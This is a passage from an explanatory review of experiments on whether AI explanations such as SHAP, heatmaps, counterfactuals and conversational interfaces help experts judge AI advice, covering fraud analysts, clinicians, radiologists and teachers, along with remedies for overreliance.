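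Accuracy is also a poor measure of this job. In the 2022 experiment, an analyst who approved every order would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition, without catching a single fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the revenue lost to wrong decisions. With their estimates of the costs, the formula comes to

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,F}{4\,L}$$

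where $B$ is the value of good orders that the analysts blocked, $F$ the value of fraudulent orders they approved, and $L$ the value of all good orders. Blocking a good order for $100 costs the retailer $80, since some customers will pay another way and most will return. Approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

By this measure, the gain in accuracy from the score was worth little. Analysts with the score blocked fewer good orders but caught almost the same share of frauds, 49.3 percent compared with 48.6 percent without it. With the three explainers, they caught between 38 and 41 percent. There were only about 75 frauds per condition, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped analysts find fraud.

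These results come from three people at one retailer, and from orders the model was uncertain about. An explanation of an uncertain score may add little for an analyst who can already see the order. Explanations might be more useful for clearer cases, but the retailer doesn't send those to analysts.

### Clinicians who follow part of the advice

Doctors often have more choices than approving or blocking. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians an AI's treatment recommendations for real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening condition that doctors treat in very different ways. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. According to Haas and colleagues' summary, the clinicians also rated the AI more useful when it showed which features mattered, and found comparisons between alternative treatments especially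 persuasive.

Some clinicians ignored the AI's advice and some followed it, but they often followed one part and rejected or postponed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, if the AI recommends more fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, a doctor might start the drug but wait an hour before deciding on the fluid. Recording only agreement or disagreement would misdescribe that decision. It is also hard to judge whether the doctor was right to wait, because patients with sepsis can do badly even after the best possible treatment. The study can therefore show how experts use advice, but not whether explanations led them to follow the right parts of it.

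*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found a closer link between reported trust and behaviour. Clinicians received an AI's results alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour any version. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. Acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability ratings.

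So reported trust can go with a greater willingness to follow advice. That is not the same as making better decisions, as a common measure of acceptance, the weight of advice, makes clear:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A doctor who plans to give two units of blood, sees an AI recommend four and settles on three has moved halfway towards the AI's recommendation, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The number is the same whether the patient needed four units or two, so a clinical explanation that raises it may be helping doctors follow good advice or leading them dangerously towards bad advice.

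Trust ratings can also reflect an AI's quality even when its explanations make no difference to decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, people made medical diagnoses with a conversational AI whose reliability varied between conditions, and they trusted the more reliable AI more. The format of the explanation, such as a decision tree or highlighted text, also changed their trust, but it had no significant effect on their diagnostic accuracy, and no format clearly widened the gap in trust between the reliable and the unreliable AI.

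In everyday use, experts may not look at the explanations at all. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that, after an hour of training, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the SHAP explanations in a system that planned their shifts. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). The researchers acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and they didn't test whether the nurses read the charts correctly.

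### Heatmaps for radiologists and factory workers

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve experts' decisions comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions, for lung lesions. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a random half of each group also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the score. The table gives average percentages, with the last two rows calculated from the published rates.

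| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1 | 83.8 | 88.6 | 96.3 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 72.4 | 82.1 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 42.3 | 49.2 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Difference ($D$) | 30.1 | 32.9 | 79.9 | 95.5 |

Heatmaps significantly raised balanced accuracy in both experiments, but they seem to have worked differently in each. Factory workers became better at telling the AI's correct outputs from its mistakes. The main change among radiologists was that they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and $D$ hardly changed. Their balanced accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right.

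Haas and colleagues take the radiologists' result as a sign that explanations may promote overreliance. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the difference amounts to about one extra accepted mistake for every three radiologists with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. If the rates in the table stayed the same, heatmaps would increase the number of correct answers even with an AI that was right only half the time.

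However, a count of correct answers doesn't separate missed lesions from false alarms. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4 percent of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists without heatmaps reported lesions in about 32 percent of the healthy lungs, and those with heatmaps did so in about 23 percent. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary scans, but the heatmaps didn't help radiologists find more disease.

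The difference between the two jobs may come from how easily people can check a highlighted area. A factory worker can look there and see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist may look at a faint shadow and remain unsure. Heatmaps also raised untrained crowdworkers' balanced accuracy on the factory task by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being shown where to look, which requires little expertise and no judgement of the AI's reasoning. Comparing heatmaps with plain arrows to the same spots would test this.

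The experiments had a comparison group and cases in which the AI was wrong, but no false heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study that mixed some systematically biased explanations with real ones and found a gain of only 1.5 points. They think the biased explanations may have reduced trust in the AI. If so, the larger gain in their own experiments may depend on heatmaps that rarely mislead.

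### What the reviews found

Reviews also find that explanations have mixed effects. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 53 studies featured explanations or information about the AI's uncertainty, which had both positive and negative effects. Of the review's 87 studies that compared people working with and without AI, 76 reported positive outcomes, but most of that evidence concerns the benefit of AI itself, like that of the score in the 2022 fraud experiment.

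*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 20 papers on explanations, with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps accompanied complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations took more mental effort, slowed people down or failed to increase trust. This fits the experiments with radiologists and fraud analysts quite well. These counts and descriptions don't give an average effect size, and an average would be hard to interpret because some studies measure trust, others agreement with the AI and others correct decisions. For example, a study in which explanations increased reliance on a mediocre AI could count as a success or a failure, depending on the measure.

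Few studies of explanations involve the people who would use them. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which only 11 percent relied on feedback from healthcare professionals, and almost half didn't evaluate the explanations at all. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11 percent included a user study, so at most 11 percent included one with domain experts. The classification is approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked. The sample also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies.

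Newer experiments may change this picture. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, August 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images. According to the article, adding explanations to an AI's recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations, because people can find the mere presence of an explanation too persuasive.

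### Validating an explainer by asking experts

Many researchers use experts' agreement as evidence that an explainer works. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a prediction and an explanation drawn from SHAP, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. On average, they agreed or somewhat agreed 96.9 percent of the time. The paper presents this as a test of the explanations' clinical validity, but the question measured whether the explanations seemed plausible to the staff, not whether they were faithful to how the model made its predictions.

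Validating an explainer by how much experts agree with its output is circular. A hospital wants explanations so that its experts can check whether a model's reasoning is sound. If it chooses the explainer whose output the experts agree with most, it favours explainers that make any model look sound, and models will then tend to pass the experts' checks even when their reasoning is unsound.

Suppose a hospital is considering 100 models for reading chest X-rays, and 20 of them rely on a tag in the corner of the image. Explainer A is faithful, so it highlights the lung for 80 models and the tag for the other 20. Explainer B highlights the lung every time. Radiologists who approve whenever they see the lung highlighted will approve 80 percent of A's explanations and all of B's. A's rate is lower only because it reveals the 20 bad models. The hospital picks B for its higher rate, so the radiologists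 never learn about those models.

Experts' agreement with an explanation is informative once someone has separately shown that the explainer is faithful. It can also show that the explanation is readable and uses terms they recognise. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians rated SHAP's rankings highly for fitting their clinical experience, but it says the ratings should not be taken as evidence of clinical benefit.

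People often judge explanations by whether they agree with expert knowledge because they don't know how else to check them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers. The most common check was comparing the explanations with expert knowledge, which 15 had done. Twelve had used quantitative measures, and four had run a user study. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of their main difficulties.

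*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) scored the three explainers from the fraud experiments by how closely their features matched those that analysts consider important. For fraudulent orders, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, SHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, where higher means a closer match. Such a score might help predict which explainer analysts will find useful, but it doesn't measure how correctly each one describes the model. The scores also didn't match the analysts' confidence in 2022, when they were most often sure of their decisions with LIME.

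## What helps experts judge explanations better?

Two ways of helping people judge a model's advice and explanations have reasonable support. People accepted fewer of an AI's mistakes when they had to think about a case before seeing its advice, and a short warning made them less likely to treat the patterns a model had found as causes. But almost all the participants were lay people, and none of the main experiments included a deliberately false explanation, so they don't show whether any remedy helps an expert notice one.

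| Remedy | Error it targets | Who took part in the main tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking before seeing the advice | Accepting advice without checking it | 199 lay people, 19 veterinary radiologists |
| A warning about causes | Reading the model's patterns as causes | 364 lay people |
| A causal diagram | Overlooking how inputs affect one another | 18 lay people |
| Counterfactuals with ranges | Generalising badly from one example | 236 lay people |
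| A conversation | Not finding the explanation one needs | 306 lay people |
| A readable model | Believing an unfaithful explanation | 56 teachers, who gave only preferences |

### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's advice immediately may never form an answer of their own to compare with it. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt this habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures on 199 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

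Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

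Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
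| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people who had no AI did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the averages imply that correct choices fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right. On these figures, $D$, the gap between how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice, grew from about 8 points to 19. People with forcing were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical.

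They also found the system more complex, and people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but that was true of the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. In choosing which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent).

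*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared showing 19 practising veterinary radiologists an AI's findings from the start with showing the findings only after the radiologists had made a provisional decision. Those who decided first considered the AI's advice less useful, so a hospital that asked radiologists to decide first might get complaints.

Later evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists it among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce how much an AI's recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort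 than solving the task. Forcing may have failed in the psychiatric experiment because a prediction of violence can't be checked as easily as a missing ingredient can be checked against a photograph.

A first decision also depends on the skill of the person making it. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers gave 228 physicians difficult cases, including one per physician without AI advice. The physicians' unaided choices were optimal only 47.1 percent of the time, as judged by a panel of five sepsis experts. Doctors who become more attached to their first answer will sometimes reject advice that would have improved it.

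These experiments concern advice, and deciding first looks less promising for judging explanations. The educators in Swamy and colleagues' study and the doctors in Han and colleagues' study all committed to their own view before seeing an explanation. About half the educators still chose the decoy at least once, and the doctors still gave credit for plausible regions with low F-scores. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the first step, so deciding first may have helped a little. But it mainly gives experts a belief to compare with the explanation, which tests whether the explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

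### Warning that the model is not the world

One kind of warning is meant to stop people from reading a statement about the model as a statement about causes. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) began by measuring how much explanations encourage this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary.

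One group considered nine factors, such as having an advanced degree or an office plant, with no mention of AI. Another group also read that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. For each factor, everyone rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected employees with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more.

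Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw the counterfactuals were slightly more willing to recommend an office plant as a way to get high pay. Their expectations were not significantly higher, so they hadn't just decided that office plants were a better sign of high pay.

In a second experiment, with 271 people, half of each group also read a note. Those who saw counterfactuals read that "AI systems learn correlations in data", that a correlated factor does not necessarily cause a higher salary, and that the explanations also described correlations. The note lowered their recommendations enough that they no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

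Participants saw the note on its own page and again just before the questions. A teacher who reads a similar warning in a manual in September may not think of it when she looks at a chart in March. If she has believed for twenty years that watching videos early helps students, that belief may also be harder to change than the ones the note corrected. In the first experiment, the counterfactuals had no significant effect on recommendations about education or sector of employment, probably because people already thought that these affect pay. The note therefore corrected beliefs that people had just picked up from an explanation.

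The note also lowered recommendations for almost all of the factors, and nothing in it would help readers tell real causes from false ones. In the invented course, where prior knowledge leads students both to watch early and to pass, a warning might stop the teacher from making everyone watch early. But if students had been assigned by coin flip to watch early or not, the chart would have been good advice, and the same warning might have led her to ignore it.

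A warning doesn't make up for an unfaithful explanation either. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned the law students in their study that the explanations showed correlations, but most of those whose explanation hid the model's use of race and gender still trusted the model.

### Showing the causal structure

A causal diagram can show the teacher another reason why early watchers pass, which the warning leaves out. In the invented course, arrows would run from prior knowledge to both early watching and passing, with no arrow between those two.

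*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) describes a program that draws such diagrams and makes predictions from them, so the diagram is the model. An algorithm proposes the arrows, and a person corrects them using knowledge of the field. In the paper's housing example, an analyst decides that an area's distance from the city can affect how industrial it is, but not the reverse.

To compare the diagram with SHAP charts of the same model, 18 lay people used both. They had to reach a target, such as a lower house price, with as few changes to the inputs as possible. Some inputs had no effect. For example, if industry affects house prices only through property tax, changing the amount of industry does nothing to the predicted price once the user has fixed the tax.

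People made an average of 5.68 changes to inputs that had no effect when they used SHAP and 3.00 when they used the diagram, 47 percent fewer. SHAP correctly scored these inputs zero, but people changed them anyway, partly because they suspected indirect effects. The diagram blurred the inactive arrows, which made it clear that there were no indirect effects.

People made fewer changes in total with the diagram (an average of 10.21, compared with 12.74), but the difference wasn't significant. The study had 18 participants, which may have been too few to establish a difference of that size. Hoque and Mueller suggest that people with the diagram spent more effort on the inputs that mattered, but their averages hardly support this, since changes to those inputs rose only from 7.06 to 7.21. Participants rated their understanding much higher with the diagram (6.11 out of 7, compared with 4.34),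 but their trust didn't improve.

The study tested whether people understood the model, but not whether they would notice a wrong arrow. This matters because an arrow is a stronger claim than a bar in a chart. Hoque and Mueller acknowledge that confounders can make a link look stronger or weaker than it is. The three experts who tried the program, all machine-learning practitioners, wanted it to include disclaimers about its causal claims. Size is another limit, because Hoque and Mueller restrict their diagrams to about five to nine variables, while the educators' models used 110 features.

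Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed, put causal knowledge into the scores instead. One common version of SHAP uses the prediction one would expect after learning the values of some features. The causal version uses the prediction one would expect after setting them:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Here "do" means that someone changes the features from outside, which can alter their effects but not their causes. For the model in the invented course that sees both inputs but uses only prior knowledge, making a student watch early leaves the expected prediction at the average of 0.65, because it doesn't change what she already knows. For a student who has prior knowledge and watches early, early watching therefore gets a score of 0 and prior knowledge gets the full 0.25, compared with 0.075 and 0.175 in the version that fills in typical values.

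The quality of the scores depends on the full or partial causal graph that people supply. If an analyst wrongly specified that watching early gives students their prior knowledge, the scores would go back to 0.075 and 0.175.

It also can't reveal a confounder that is missing from the model. The scores still have to add up to the gap between this prediction and the average, so if early watching is the only input, it gets the whole gap of +0.15, even when the analyst knows the correct causal graph.

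### Giving ranges instead of single values

An ordinary counterfactual gives one set of changed input values. It might show that an AI would have valued a house at 50,000 less if the living area had been 90 square metres, but a reader can't tell whether 85 would have led to the same valuation. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 85 to 95 square metres.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested these ranges on 236 online participants who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each group saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or ranges. Only the group with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. When participants could later either make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI, those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those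 who had seen no explanations.

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. Only ranges beat the control group, and the others narrowly failed to do so. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

The claim that ranges improved understanding is also doubtful. Participants could see the AI's prediction while they made their estimates. They generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so simply moving closer to its prediction would tend to improve their estimates. In another part of the experiment, participants estimated both the price and the AI's prediction before seeing that prediction, and the groups did not differ significantly on either estimate.

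The extra reliance on the AI disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. They also didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people given ranges knew when to rely on it. Clinicians might still find a range of safe blood pressures more useful than a single value, so it would be worth testing ranges with them.

### Explaining through conversation

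Many clinicians want several kinds of explanation together, but offering many charts helps only if they know which one to open. With a conversational system, a doctor could ask why a patient's risk is high and then what would lower it.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this idea on 306 online participants who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone. They could then change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw no explanations. The other groups could consult the same five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that also brought up the participant's own reasons, or a chat run by the language model GPT-4.

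| | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right | Overall accuracy | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat with own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

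With every kind of explanation, people were much more likely to give up a correct answer because the AI disagreed. This happened most often with the language-model chat, significantly more than with the dashboard. The exact percentages are uncertain because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, which gave each person few chances to resist bad advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

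According to the paper's abstract, conversation gave people a better understanding and more trust than the dashboard did, but the tests found no significant difference in either. One measure of understanding compared the features people considered most important with SHAP's ranking, and people who used the language-model chat did significantly worse on it than the other groups that received explanations. This measure is imperfect because someone can understand which features the AI relies on and still think others matter more.

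He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. That would fit the results, though they didn't test it separately. One version of the chat brought up people's own reasons and was designed to work partly like cognitive forcing. It didn't significantly increase trust or appropriate reliance compared with the simpler chat. Everyone in the experiment had first decided alone, but that wasn't enough to prevent overreliance.

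Experts may be harder to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that, when shown explanations, experienced physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than lay people did. It also reports that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. Written explanations call for the same caution, since clinicians relied too heavily on them in *Fool Me Once?* and accepted more advice when it came with clinical text as well as SHAP.

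### Replacing the explainer with a readable model

Some researchers would rather abandon post-hoc explanations than improve them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the approach is paradoxical. If an explainer's simple model matched the original completely, people could understand the original and wouldn't need an explainer. So whenever people do need one, its explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

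This argument shows that a post-hoc explanation can't be complete, but one can still be true. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have predicted a fail if a student had attempted four problems. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the number of problems and running the model again. If the model predicts a fail, the explanation is right about that change, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

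The practical case for readable models is stronger, because if people can follow the model directly, no separate explanation can misrepresent it. Readable models may be less accurate than complex ones. Hoque and Mueller acknowledge this risk for causal models, but cite cases in which causal or linear models predicted better.

A readable model can still be confounded. In the invented course, the model whose only input is when students watched is a single rule that gives one pass rate for those who watched early and another for the rest. Every teacher could understand this rule, but it would still mislead a teacher who wanted to know whether to make everyone watch early.

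Afroogh and colleagues also recommend verification, in which domain experts check a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without relying on an explanation of how it works. This would catch a model that predicts badly, but it would not catch the single rule as long as students kept behaving as before. The teacher would discover the rule's flaw only after changing the course and finding that the pass rate stayed the same.

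People also have to recognize the faults they can see in a readable model. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study could read the model's curves directly but still explained away the artificial spike at age 38. The 56 teachers preferred InterpretCC, another readable model, but their preference doesn't show whether they would have spotted such a fault.

Readable models make it easier to notice missing inputs. A teacher who can see every input may realise that prior knowledge is missing, which she might not notice from a chart of the ten most important features. But she could also learn this from a list of the model's inputs, without replacing the model.
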